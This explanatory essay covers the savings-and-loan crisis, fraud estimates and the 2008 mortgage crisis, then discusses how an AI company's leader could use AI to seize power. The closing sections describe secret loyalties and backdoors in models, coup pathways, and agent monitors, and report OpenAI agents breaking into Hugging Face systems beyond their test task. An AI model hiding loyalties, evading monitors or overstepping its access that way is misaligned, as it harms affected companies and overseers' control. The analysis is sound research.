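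Texas thrifts met almost all these conditions by 1983, and the rule changes of 1980 to 1982 had created several of them at once. Black expects fraudulent lenders to gather where the conditions are worst, and the national commission found that the typical large failure was a state-chartered thrift with shareholders, in Texas or California, where supervision was loosest. But Black developed his theory from the same crisis, so the thrifts are not an independent test of the list. It is also hard to say which conditions mattered most, because so many arrived together.

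### Edwin Gray changes his mind

Edwin Gray, a former aide to Ronald Reagan, became chairman of the Bank Board in 1983 and at first supported deregulation. By Black's account, he changed his mind after watching a video of a Texas development in which several small thrifts had committed widespread fraud. Black dates the video to 1983, while other accounts put it in March 1984, the month Empire Savings failed.

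From early 1985 a thrift needed the Board's approval to grow by more than 25 percent a year. The Board limited direct investments at about the same time, which led to its conflict with Lincoln Savings. In July 1985 Gray moved the examiners from the federal payroll to the regional Home Loan Banks, which could hire more of them and pay them better.

The growth limit was effective against the fraud because a looting thrift that has to slow down can no longer hide its old losses behind the income from new loans. The industry's assets grew by about 19 percent in 1983 and 20 percent in 1984, then by only 9 percent in each of the next two years. Profits almost disappeared in 1986, and the industry lost $7.8 billion in 1987. The fall in oil prices contributed to those losses, so Gray's rules were only partly responsible for exposing them.

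Gray had few allies. Black says that almost every economist opposed stricter rules, with Paul Volcker the main exception. Gray also warned Congress, but The Texas Observer (1989) reported that he "was brushed off".

### Why regulators took so long

One reason was a shortage of examiners. The Texas Observer counted 116 low-paid examiners for the 510 thrifts in the five-state region that included Texas, or more than four thrifts for each examiner. The Board also made poor use of the examiners it had. Until Gray's reform, they reported to Washington, while the authority to act on the examiners' findings belonged to supervisors at the regional Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts themselves owned. According to the FDIC, supervisors sometimes received examination reports months late and often did not follow the recommendations. Examiners suspected supervisors of being overpaid friends of the industry,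 and supervisors thought of examiners as "low paid, heavy drinking specialists in trivial details".

The Board had only about five enforcement lawyers, too few for long court fights, so its staff accepted weaker settlement terms and pursued only the strongest cases. They also avoided accusing thrifts of unsafe practices because there were few precedents for such cases, and this avoidance kept new precedents from developing.

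The government also had reasons to delay closing insolvent thrifts. Black told the economists who discussed Akerlof and Romer's paper that the insurance fund was itself insolvent, so the people running it had the same incentive to gamble as the owner of a failing thrift. The Reagan administration's policy was to close an insolvent thrift only if it ran out of cash, and an insured thrift could almost always raise cash by taking new deposits. James Tobin, another economist in the discussion, recalled that when William Seidman, as head of the FDIC, once requested more regulators, the White House replied that he might not have understood whose administration he worked for.

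Thrifts also had influence in Congress. Akerlof and Romer say that the industry's lobbyists tried to postpone action until the losses were too large for the industry to cover, so that taxpayers would have to pay. This strategy made sense even for honest thrifts, which would otherwise have faced a heavy levy to cover their competitors' fraud.

Jim Wright, a Texas Democrat who became Speaker of the House in 1987, delayed a bill to refill the insurance fund while he pressed the Board to go easier on Texas thrift owners. Black writes in *Reflections on Geithner’s Hatred for Prosecuting Criminal Contributors* that Wright was furious to learn that the FBI was investigating 400 people over the thrift frauds, most of them Texans. Congress passed the bill in August 1987, but it raised only $10.8 billion, far less than the losses by then.

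Reported profits made it easy to argue for delay. The industry had its most profitable year of the decade in 1985, the same year the number of insolvent thrifts peaked. The table counts a thrift as insolvent if its debts exceeded its assets, excluding goodwill. The last column is calculated from the FDIC's figures.

| Year | Industry profit ($ billion) | Insolvent thrifts at year-end | Thrifts that failed | Cost of failures, as a share of the failed thrifts' assets |
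|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.1 | 415 | 73 | 7% |
| 1983 | 1.9 | 515 | 51 | 3% |
| 1984 | 1.0 | 695 | 26 | 16% |
| 1985 | 3.7 | 705 | 54 | 33% |
| 1986 | 0.1 | 672 | 65 | 52% |
| 1987 | −7.8 | 672 | 59 | 38% |
| 1988 | −13.4 | 508 | 190 | 48% |

Interest rates were much lower in 1988 than in 1982, so the old mortgages should have cost the government less. Yet the cost of a thrift failure rose from a few cents to about 50 cents per dollar of the thrift's assets, which suggests that the newer loans caused most of the damage.

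### From warning to closure

Empire Savings failed about two years after Spencer Blain took charge, which was fast for the time. Lincoln stayed open for almost two years after the San Francisco office recommended seizing it. Developers were warning about the Dallas market in 1982, but the large wave of failures did not come until 1988.

The insolvency figures suggest that delays of three years or more were common. In 1985 regulators closed 54 thrifts and arranged mergers for ten others. At that rate, they would have needed eleven years to deal with the 705 that were insolvent. From 1985 to the end of 1987, they closed or merged about 200 thrifts, though 695 had been insolvent at the end of 1984. Some of the others recovered or found a merger partner on their own, but hundreds were still open and insolvent. Not every insolvent thrift was fraudulent, but when an owner was looting, each extra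 year brought more deposits and more loans.

Black says that regulators closed some frauds while the thrifts were still reporting record profits. They looked for what he calls markers, practices that make sense only for a lender that does not expect to be repaid, such as seeking inflated appraisals or lending to people with a history of default. Markers are more useful than profits because a looter cannot easily remove them without giving up the fraud. They could also persuade jurors, who might not follow the accounts but could see that no honest lender would behave this way. Most of the closures still came after the industry's losses had become obvious.

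The government lacked the money to close the rest. In 1988 the Bank Board, by then under Danny Wall, sold many insolvent Texas thrifts in groups and promised the buyers federal help. In August 1989 Congress abolished the Board and its insurance fund, tightened the capital rules and provided tax money to close insolvent thrifts. Gray's rules had slowed the industry's growth four years earlier, but many of the looted thrifts stayed open until this money arrived.

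### The prosecutions

A case usually began with a criminal referral, a report in which an examiner or someone at the thrift described a suspected crime, named the suspects and estimated the loss. The referral went through the regulator's offices to the FBI and the local federal prosecutor. Black says the thrift regulators made well over 10,000 referrals and trained FBI agents and prosecutors to understand the schemes. At the peak, about 1,000 FBI agents and forensic experts worked on the thrift cases.

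Regulators and prosecutors also drew up a list of the 100 most important cases, so that large frauds would not wait behind smaller ones that were easier to prove. A copy leaked to *The New York Times* in October 1990, and Akerlof and Romer used it to identify suspect thrifts. Black told The Intercept's *An Idiot's Guide to Prosecuting Corporate Fraud* (2016) that a prosecutor with a case on the list had to report every month to someone who complained if the case was not progressing.

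In Dallas, bank regulators, FBI agents and prosecutors worked in a single task force. The Attorney General announced similar teams for about two dozen cities in December 1989, but GAO's *Bank and Thrift Criminal Fraud* (1993) found that only two others, in New England and San Diego, resembled the one in Dallas. Justice Department officials could not require other agencies to lend staff, and the thrift regulator withdrew some of its people in a dispute over who would pay for their time.

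Black reports more than 1,000 felony convictions in priority cases and calls this the most successful effort ever against elite white-collar criminals. Other counts differ because they cover different people. An early Department of Justice tally listed more than 400 convictions for major fraud at financial institutions, including those of 134 thrift executives or directors. GAO counted 2,603 convictions between October 1988 and June 1992, but that figure includes bank fraud as well as thrift fraud, and customers as well as executives. According to Newsweek (2014), Black helped prosecutors convict more than 3,000 bankers, a third of them senior executives.

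Black's own figure is plausible beside these, but it covers "senior insiders and their co-conspirators", so it does not mean that 1,000 thrift executives went to prison. The Intercept reports his estimate that the priority list led to the prosecution of 600 officials from 300 thrifts, which may be a better guide to how many insiders faced charges.

By GAO's count, judges sent 77 percent of offenders to prison, most for less than two years, and fewer than 2 percent received more than ten years. Courts ordered about $850 million in fines and restitution, but the government had collected less than 5 percent of it by July 1992. GAO could not say whether the programme was working, because nobody knew how much fraud had taken place. The Justice Department disputed the report and said it was doing a very good job.

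Calavita and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of thrift wrongdoers would never be prosecuted. They also found that the referral system had missed many people, since more than a third of those indicted in major Texas cases had not appeared in any referral. Their conclusion is compatible with Black's, because the government could convict more financial executives than ever before and still leave an owner with good odds of escaping. C(F), Akerlof and Romer's term for the expected legal cost of fraud, may have remained low for most owners. It was probably even lower in 1983, when they were deciding whether to loot, since most of these convictions came after 1988.

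## How much of the damage looting explains

In *The Savings and Loan Debacle Twenty-Five Years Later*, Steinreich (2014) complained that economists still had not agreed on what caused the thrift crisis. One difficulty is that people count different things when they estimate how much of the $152.9 billion bill to blame on looting. Charles Keating and his family drew more than $41.5 million in salaries and perks from Lincoln Savings in five years, according to Calavita and colleagues, and Lincoln's failure cost the government about $2.8 billion. Counting only the family's pay would attribute less than 2 percent of that loss to looting, while counting the whole cost of every looted thrift would attribute all of it, including whatever an honest owner would have lost too. The useful figure is the loss that an honest owner would have avoided. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have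 to estimate it by comparing looted thrifts with others.

### Akerlof and Romer's estimates

Akerlof and Romer first added up the cost of resolving suspect thrifts. They took the names from the leaked list of priority cases and from a list of prosecutions kept by the Resolution Trust Corporation, the agency that Congress created in 1989 to close or sell failed thrifts. They added two thrifts from the lawsuit against Michael Milken. The total for the thrifts for which they could find figures was $54 billion.

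They offered this estimate only as an order of magnitude. It leaves out Empire Savings and another notorious Texas thrift, Vernon Savings, because prosecutors had brought those cases too early for the lists. Vernon alone cost $1.3 billion, and 96 percent of its loans were in default when regulators took it over. But some of the $54 billion may have been left over from the interest-rate losses of the 1970s. The government had also sold many Texas thrifts in groups, and for these the paper uses the cost of the whole group. These costs total nearly $20 billion, more than a third of the estimate, and may include thrifts that nobody suspected.

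Robert Hall objected that he could not tell whether $54 billion was a large share without a comparable total. The published paper gives a total of $140 billion in 1993 dollars, which would put the suspect thrifts' share just under 40%, though costs from different years are not handled the same way in the two figures. A bigger problem is that a single prosecution was enough to put a thrift on the list, and its whole loss then counted toward the $54 billion.

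Akerlof and Romer's other estimates compare thrifts that were easy to loot with similar institutions that were not. A mutual thrift is harder to loot because it has no shareholders who can pay themselves a large dividend, and its managers may lose their jobs if it fails. The economist Benjamin Esty found that 26.8 percent of stockholder-owned thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutuals.

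Akerlof and Romer then asked what the crisis would have cost if every thrift had behaved like a mutual after 1982. They worked out what failed mutuals had cost the government per dollar of mutual assets and applied that rate to the whole industry. The result was $26.8 billion in 1982 dollars. With interest at the Treasury bill rate, that grows to just under $60 billion by 1993, against the actual $140 billion. Mutuals held about two-thirds of the industry's assets in 1982, so the totals divide roughly like this:

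| Cost in 1993 dollars ($ billion, rounded) | Mutuals | Stockholder-owned thrifts | All thrifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| If all thrifts had lost money at the mutuals' rate | 40 | 20 | 60 |

On these figures, the stockholder-owned thrifts cost about five times as much as they would have if they had behaved like mutuals. Between 1982 and 1987, the mutuals' total assets hardly changed, while those of the stockholder-owned thrifts more than quadrupled. Many of their new investments lost money.

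The difference of $80 billion includes gambling as well as looting. It may be too small, because some mutuals were looted too. Mutuals accounted for 8 percent of the costs on the list of suspect thrifts, and allowing for this would lower the $60 billion by about $9 billion. But the $80 billion may also be too large, because many stockholder-owned thrifts were in Texas, where the fall in oil prices would have hurt honest lenders as well.

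Some mutuals also converted to stockholder-owned thrifts during the decade. If one later failed, the calculation attributes its entire loss to stockholder ownership, which is fair only if the thrift was solvent when it converted. Akerlof and Romer think this assumption is reasonable, because investors who did not expect to loot would not have bought shares in an insolvent thrift, and because the Bank Board required positive net worth. That requirement is weaker evidence of solvency than they suggest, since the Board's accounting rules let thrifts count goodwill as capital.

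Akerlof and Romer finally compare the thrifts with mutual savings banks, which held similar assets but answered to a stricter regulator, the FDIC. The FDIC spent about $7 billion rescuing savings banks between 1981 and 1986. Savings banks had a quarter of the thrifts' assets, so Akerlof and Romer estimate that the same policy could have ended the thrift crisis for about $28 billion. That is close to the national commission's $25 billion estimate for closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983.

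These figures support the view that the losses were still manageable in 1982 and grew several times larger because of what happened next. They do not show how much of that growth came from looting. The savings-bank figure also stops in 1986, before property prices collapsed in the Northeast, where most savings banks were, and before several large ones failed in the early 1990s.

### Carelessness, gambling or looting

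Hall thought the savings-bank comparison could be explained by managerial incompetence just as well as by looting. He likened the thrifts' insurer to someone who hands a stranger his Visa card and does not watch how it is used. The stranger may steal or simply overspend, and closer supervision would reduce the loss in either case. Hall found the comparison with mutuals more convincing, because the same regulators supervised both kinds of thrift. It bothered him a little that 8 percent of mutuals had failed, although their structure rules out most forms of looting. Those failures are less puzzling given that high interest rates had made much of the industry insolvent before the looting began.

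The comparison with mutuals still does little to separate looting from gambling, because a shareholder gains when a risky loan succeeds, while a mutual's manager gains little. Stockholder-owned thrifts would therefore have failed more often even if none of their owners had looted. Esty presented his figures in a study of risk-taking.

Gregory Mankiw doubted that any of the evidence could show whether owners' first motive was gambling or looting, since a gambler has good reason to loot as well. Akerlof and Romer had relied on evidence of loans so bad that no reasonable lender could have expected repayment. Mankiw replied that gambling for resurrection does not attract the best businessmen, so some owners would have made foolish loans while hoping for a profit. After a bad shock, such as the fall in oil prices, a very risky loan is also hard to tell from a hopeless one.

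Thrifts in strong markets offer a test of Mankiw's argument. Calavita and colleagues report that every thrift with more than 10 percent of its assets in direct investments before mid-1984 failed, including those in California, where property prices were soaring. In Cato Unbound's *Surreal Fiddling While Rome Burns* (2008), Black similarly argues that ordinary risk cannot explain record profits followed by certain and unusually costly failure, because some gambles should pay off. If twenty thrifts each had an independent one-in-five chance of success, the chance of all twenty failing would be only about 1 percent. Neither source gives the number of thrifts in the group. Property investments in one state also tend to succeed or fail together, but in a rising market that should have saved more of the thrifts.

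Calavita and colleagues also argue that a rational gambler would have spread his money over many risky projects, whereas the worst thrifts lent huge sums to single borrowers. This argument fails because limited liability rewards an owner for large swings in value, and spreading the money makes large swings less likely. They add that fewer than a third of thrifts took up high-risk investments when the whole industry was insolvent at market prices, although the gambling theory predicts that nearly all would. The same objection applies to looting, since an insolvent thrift is worth nothing to an honest owner. Both theories need to explain why most managers did neither, and the number of mutuals is probably a large part of the answer.

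The evidence on how thrifts checked borrowers is stronger. A Bank Board review in 1988 found bad underwriting at 125 of the 147 failed thrifts for which it had enough information, and at 45 of 49 in Texas. Careless managers could have produced these results at first, but they should have improved when regulators told them what was wrong. GAO found that 22 of the 26 costly failed thrifts it studied had signed agreements to change their unsafe practices, and that half of those broke them.

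GAO also found that 62 percent of these thrifts had changed hands before they became insolvent. The new owners may have been opportunists or just inexperienced. Excessive salaries and benefits, which GAO found at 17 of the 26 thrifts according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Than a Whiff of Fraud*, point more towards looting. This finding partly fills the gap Hall noticed in the evidence on what insiders received, but it does not show how much insiders took.

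Neither gambling nor carelessness alone explains well what happened at the worst thrifts. But those thrifts were a small part of the thousand or more that failed, and much of the evidence about them comes from investigators who were looking for fraud.

### What other investigators counted

Estimates of fraud's role are highest when they count every failed thrift that had any fraud in it. A GAO official told a House hearing that his office had found fraud or insider abuse in every failure it examined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fraud May Have Big Role in S&L Failures, GAO Says*. Estimates are lower when they count only the failures that fraud helped to cause, and lower still when they measure how much money the fraud cost. Most of the estimates in this table appear in Calavita and colleagues' book.

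| Who made the estimate | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco office of the thrift regulator | Thrifts that failed in 1984–88 with evidence of fraud | 68 percent of failures |
| GAO | Thrifts in government hands by 1990 with serious criminal activity | 60 percent of thrifts |
| Dallas office of the thrift regulator, 1989 | Insolvent thrifts where insider fraud had a direct or indirect effect on the failure | 44 percent of thrifts |
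| Resolution Trust Corporation, 1992 | Thrifts where its field offices thought fraud had contributed significantly | 33 percent of thrifts |
| National commission, 1993 | Taxpayers' losses due to fraud | 10 to 15 percent of net losses |
| Bert Ely, thrift consultant, 1990 | Losses from crime, as a category separate from bad investments | 3 percent of the cost, or $5 billion |

William Seidman, who ran the Resolution Trust Corporation, said that investigators had found fraud in 60 percent of failed thrifts and that it was the main reason for the failure in half of those. That is close to the figure from his agency's field offices.

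The commission's estimate of 10 to 15 percent was partly a compromise. One member, Daniel Crippen, worried that the report made fraud look like a major cause, while another, Elliott Levitas, thought it understated fraud's effect. The report found that evidence of fraud was "invariably present" at the typical large failure. This is consistent with the estimate, since a thrift can have a crooked owner and still lose most of its money in other ways. Ten to 15 percent of the $152.9 billion total is about $15 billion to $23 billion.

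Ely's estimate is too low because he treated crime and losses on property as separate categories, although a fraudulent property loan belongs to both. By 1992 the Justice Department had calculated losses of more than $11 billion from the crimes prosecutors had charged, over twice Ely's figure for all thrift crime.

Lawrence White, an economist and former Bank Board member whose 1991 book *The S&L Debacle* is a standard account of the crisis, attributed most of the failures to deliberate risk-taking, poor judgement, excessive optimism and careless lending, made worse by falling property markets. He gave no percentage for looting, but warned that any account concentrating on fraud would be "misguided and misleading". In *The Savings and Loan Debacle*, written early this century, he traced the origins of the crisis to restrictive regulation, which the government loosened too late and just as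 it was weakening supervision. Akerlof and Romer would accept much of this, because in their theory bad rules make looting profitable. They disagree with him about what owners did once the rules had changed.

Calavita and colleagues made their own estimate from the criminal referrals at 686 failed thrifts under the Resolution Trust Corporation's control in May 1992, leaving out minor crimes such as robbery and cheque fraud by outsiders. About two-thirds of the thrifts (455) had at least one referral for suspected serious fraud. The 2,265 referrals listed 4,559 people and estimated losses of $4.97 billion. Half of the referrals involved less than $195,000, but the average was $2.2 million, so a few very large cases made up most of the total. Texas had a fifth of the thrifts but 54 percent of the reported losses.

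This total happens to be almost the same as Ely's $5 billion. Calavita and colleagues stress that their count is partial because it excludes earlier failures, frauds that nobody referred and cases that regulators handled without a referral. It also understates the damage because referrals leave out an owner's other ruinous loans and any dividends he legally paid himself out of false profits, although both count as looting. The referrals at all 59 Californian thrifts in the data reported losses of $228 million, while Lincoln, also in California, cost about twelve times as much to resolve.

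Looting therefore probably accounted for more of the cost than the commission's 10 to 15 percent, but less than the roughly 40 percent that Akerlof and Romer's list of suspect thrifts implies. Where it falls in that range depends on how much those thrifts would have lost under honest owners.

### The mortgage crisis of 2008 as a second test

Black believes that looting also caused the crisis of 2008. In his 2010 testimony he argued that American mortgage lenders had followed the thrifts' four-part recipe, and in 2015 he wrote that "fraud epidemics" drove the crisis. His example is New Century, a large subprime lender that national bank regulators ranked worst for foreclosures in the areas with the most foreclosures. In 2010 the economists Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar argued that New Century was gambling when it turned to riskier loans, after rising interest rates had reduced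 the value of its existing business. Black called their article "remarkably and inexcusably awful". Mankiw had the same disagreement with Akerlof and Romer.

The evidence on fraud is better for 2008 than for the thrifts, because researchers could compare what banks told investors about individual loans with other records of the same loans. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin 2020) reviews this work, which covers mortgages that banks bundled into bonds without a guarantee from a government agency. Such bonds grew from $1 trillion to $2.7 trillion between 2003 and 2007. John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas, and Gonzalo Maturana found that 48.8 percent of the loans had at least one of three faults: an inflated appraisal, a second mortgage that the bank had not disclosed, or a false claim that the borrower would live in the house. This figure leaves out exaggerated incomes,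 so the true proportion was probably higher.

Borrowers or brokers could have told many of these lies without the banks' knowledge, but the banks also bundled many loans into securities after outside firms they had hired found that the loans failed their checks. Eleven banks later confirmed details of this practice in settlements with the Justice Department. By Griffin's count, banks have paid at least $137 billion in public legal settlements over such securities. The lenders with the most misreporting gained market share fastest until 2006, as Gresham's dynamic would predict.

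Griffin also links the fraud to house prices. In zip codes with a lot of misreporting, prices later fell by 32.5 percent, compared with 5.4 percent where there was little. The gap was even wider in California, where prices fell by 44.6 percent in the areas with the most fraudulent lending, according to the American Economic Association. Griffin thinks that lenders who ignored whether borrowers could repay pushed prices up, much as the thrifts did in Dallas. Rising prices could also explain part of the link, because they may have made it easier for lenders to get away with false loans. Griffin acknowledges that most of the studies lack a strong way to isolate cause and effect. He also has an interest in the question, because he owns one firm that has advised the Justice Department and others on mortgage fraud and another that is suing banks over it.

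His review establishes widespread deceit, but a bank can deceive its investors without its chief executive looting it. Deciding whether executives looted requires knowing what they took. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann examined the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008 the Bear Stearns team received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. Each team received more than its shares had been worth at the start of the period, so the executives came out ahead even though shareholders who held on lost nearly everything.

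*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, covered nearly a hundred large banks and found that chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis. They lost about $30 million each on average. If they had known that their banks would fail, they would have had a strong reason to sell. Banks whose chief executives had the most to lose alongside other shareholders performed no better than the rest, and possibly worse.

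The two studies are compatible. An executive who cashes in $200 million over eight years and then loses $300 million on the shares he kept is still very rich, and his keeping them suggests that he did not expect the collapse. But the $300 million loss is a poor measure of what he would have earned by running the firm honestly, because false profits may have inflated the share price. Akerlof and Romer's test requires the firm's value under honest management, which neither study measures. Both studies' samples also leave out privately owned lenders such as Ameriquest, where Black's account of fraud from the top is more detailed.

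A third group of economists thinks the main cause was a mistake that nearly everyone made. Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen argued in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that borrowers and investors acted sensibly given their belief that house prices would keep rising. They cite a 2005 forecast by Lehman analysts, who predicted losses of about 17 percent on subprime loans if prices fell for three years but put the chance of that at 5 percent. Foote and colleagues also point out that the banks themselves lost enormous sums, which is odd if insiders were knowingly selling bad investments to outsiders.

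Their argument explains why banks kept so many of these securities, but not why they concealed the results of their own checks. A bank that was sure prices would rise could still have misled investors to sell more bonds. According to Griffin, the prices of the safest-rated bonds did not reflect the fraud, so the buyers probably did not know about it. Optimism made the losses easier to ignore, and the deceit put many more bad loans into the system, but how much each contributed is unsettled. Prosecutors convicted almost no senior bankers after 2008, so courts seldom had to decide what executives had believed.

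### The missing denominator

Even a precise figure for looting's share of the losses would not show how likely executives are to loot when they have the chance. Suppose that 300 owners looted their thrifts. The failures and losses would be the same whether 400 owners could have profited from looting or 3,000, but the share who looted would be three in four in the first case and one in ten in the second.

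Nearly all the evidence on the thrifts comes from institutions that failed. GAO's 26 costly failures, the list of priority cases and the Resolution Trust Corporation's referrals can show how often fraud occurred at failed thrifts, but not how often people with the opportunity to commit fraud did so. GAO also examined a comparison group of solvent thrifts, but it picked equal numbers of failed and healthy thrifts instead of sampling the industry, so its data cannot be used to estimate that rate either.

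Esty's figures give a better estimate because they cover stockholder-owned thrifts that survived as well as those that failed. The failure rate for stockholder-owned thrifts was 18.7 percentage points higher than for mutuals. If looting caused all of those extra failures, owners or managers had looted fewer than one in five stockholder-owned thrifts to the point of failure by 1988. Gambling and the Texas slump must account for some of the extra failures, which would lower that share, but including the many looted thrifts still open at the end of 1988 would raise it.

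Some looters may never have been discovered because their firms survived. William Nordhaus, another economist at the discussion of Akerlof and Romer's paper, suggested that similar conduct might have been common before the 1980s and that only the property slump exposed it. If so, the number of cases discovered in a slump depends on the state of the economy as well as on how executives behaved.

The 2008 loan studies avoid part of this problem because they include repaid loans as well as defaulted ones. But they count loans, and the chief executive of a lender with thousands of false ones might have planned the fraud, ignored it, or known nothing about it. To estimate how often executives loot, researchers would have to follow everyone who had the opportunity, including those whose firms survived, and work out what each of them did.

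## What the leader of an AI company could turn to personal ends

The executives in the thrift cases mostly wanted money, and Charles Keating sought political influence mainly to keep his thrift open. Some researchers worry that the leader of an AI company could use the company to gain control over a government. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that a single company, individual or country could use powerful AI to impose its interests on others, according to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

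### What the company gives its leader

The leader of an AI company controls its money, staff and records, as a banker does, and also the models it trains, which are the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A mortgage lender that wants its loan officers to behave differently has to change how it pays them, and the scrupulous ones may leave, but an AI company can retrain its model, and every copy will treat every customer in the new way.

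The company also decides whether to sell its computing power to customers or use it to run its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It has each new model before its customers do, and it can withhold a model, or some of the model's abilities, for as long as it likes.

Governments and other firms may come to depend on what the company sells. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, according to Investor.bg's *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda. Mukunda also describes a fight between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which began because Anthropic would not let its models run fully autonomous weapons. That refusal, which many people would approve of, still means that a private company can limit what a military does with a tool it has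 bought.

Elon Musk has already used that kind of power in wartime. In 2022 Ukraine asked him to extend Starlink, the satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX, to the area around Sevastopol, where it wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. *Techno-oligarchy*, a column in the newspaper Daily Sabah, compares SpaceX to the East India Company and asks where economic power ends once states cannot do without a firm's infrastructure. The comparison is overstated, because Musk's decision affected one operation and gave him no authority over Ukraine. Starlink is also a communications network and does not make decisions for the armies that use it.

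AI might make customers more deeply dependent on the company that supplies it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to policing, where officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and repair weaknesses that other people's AI could exploit. She expects auditors to need it against automated fraud and armies to need it against other armies. If one company's AI became far better than the rest, its customers might have only that company's product to defend themselves with.

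### Why seizing power has required accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the fullest version of the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They begin by arguing that a coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the state running, and others have to refrain from resisting. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991, an attempt by Soviet hardliners to depose Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament.

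Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would weaken this protection, because a leader could use it to do the work of the people who might refuse. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of government or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
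- **Secret loyalty.** The leader of an AI project has a system built with a hidden disposition to serve his interests, and other people then rely on it without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as developing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking.

Open loyalty mainly helps someone who already commands a state, but the leader of a company could use the other two. Cotra writes that if a government depended on one supplier, and that supplier had secretly trained its AI to follow the chief executive's orders, the government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents.

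Insiders who had helped Bankman-Fried at FTX testified against him. If AI systems had done their work instead, investigators would have had fewer witnesses, though they might have had more complete records.

A secret loyalty would also be harder to find than the FTX exemption, which was a piece of code that an engineer could read. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can yet read as a list of instructions. Investigators would have to infer a loyalty largely from what the model did. Davidson and colleagues add that if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to them.

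*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI systems against tampering, distinguishes secret loyalties from two simpler forms of subversion, systematic ideological bias and backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. For example, a military drone might work normally until it encounters a particular signal and then fail to fire. The paper considers attacks on AI systems unlikely for now, partly because AI is not yet essential to weapons development, but plausible in the near future. This reasoning concerns sabotage by hostile states, which would first have to get inside the company, so it is less reassuring about a company's own leader, who is already inside.

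The argument about accomplices assumes that AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, which today's systems cannot do. It also assumes that the AI would do what the leader wants, and recent experience gives reason to doubt this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not call for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the agents as a highly coordinated collective attacking targets unrelated to their task. A leader who replaced his accomplices with agents like these would also lose the people best placed to notice that the agents were pursuing something else.

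### How much work AI does inside the companies

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the use of AI agents inside an AI company. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked out the proportions from Slack messages and other internal records.

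METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
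|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26 percent | Anthropic |
| Work in which Claude collaborates or leads | More than 90 percent | Anthropic |
| Agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform | About 30,000 | Anthropic |
| Agent decisions that its monitor blocked in August | About 1 in 47,000 | Anthropic |
| Speed of improvement compared with the earlier trend | About 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's index |
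| Share of the speed-up that comes from using AI | About 80 percent, highly uncertain | METR |

The first four figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check them. METR's are independent estimates, but they depend on data that Anthropic chose to provide. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details would help competitors go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the control over information that a company needs for commercial reasons would also be useful to a dishonest leader.

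Anthropic's 30,000 agents are not equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers. Agents that employees direct interactively spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Still, agents' working hours passed those of Anthropic's human staff in March 2026. In informal polls, some employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to twelve times as fast, far more than METR's estimate of the company's overall progress would suggest.

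The agents also work under safeguards. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to people for review. These safeguards protect Anthropic against its agents, but they would protect it much less well against a leader with authority over the people who run them, just as a thrift's internal controls failed to stop its owner.

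### Capabilities that the public cannot use

AI companies already restrict access to their most powerful models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. Only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos models to selected organisations. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

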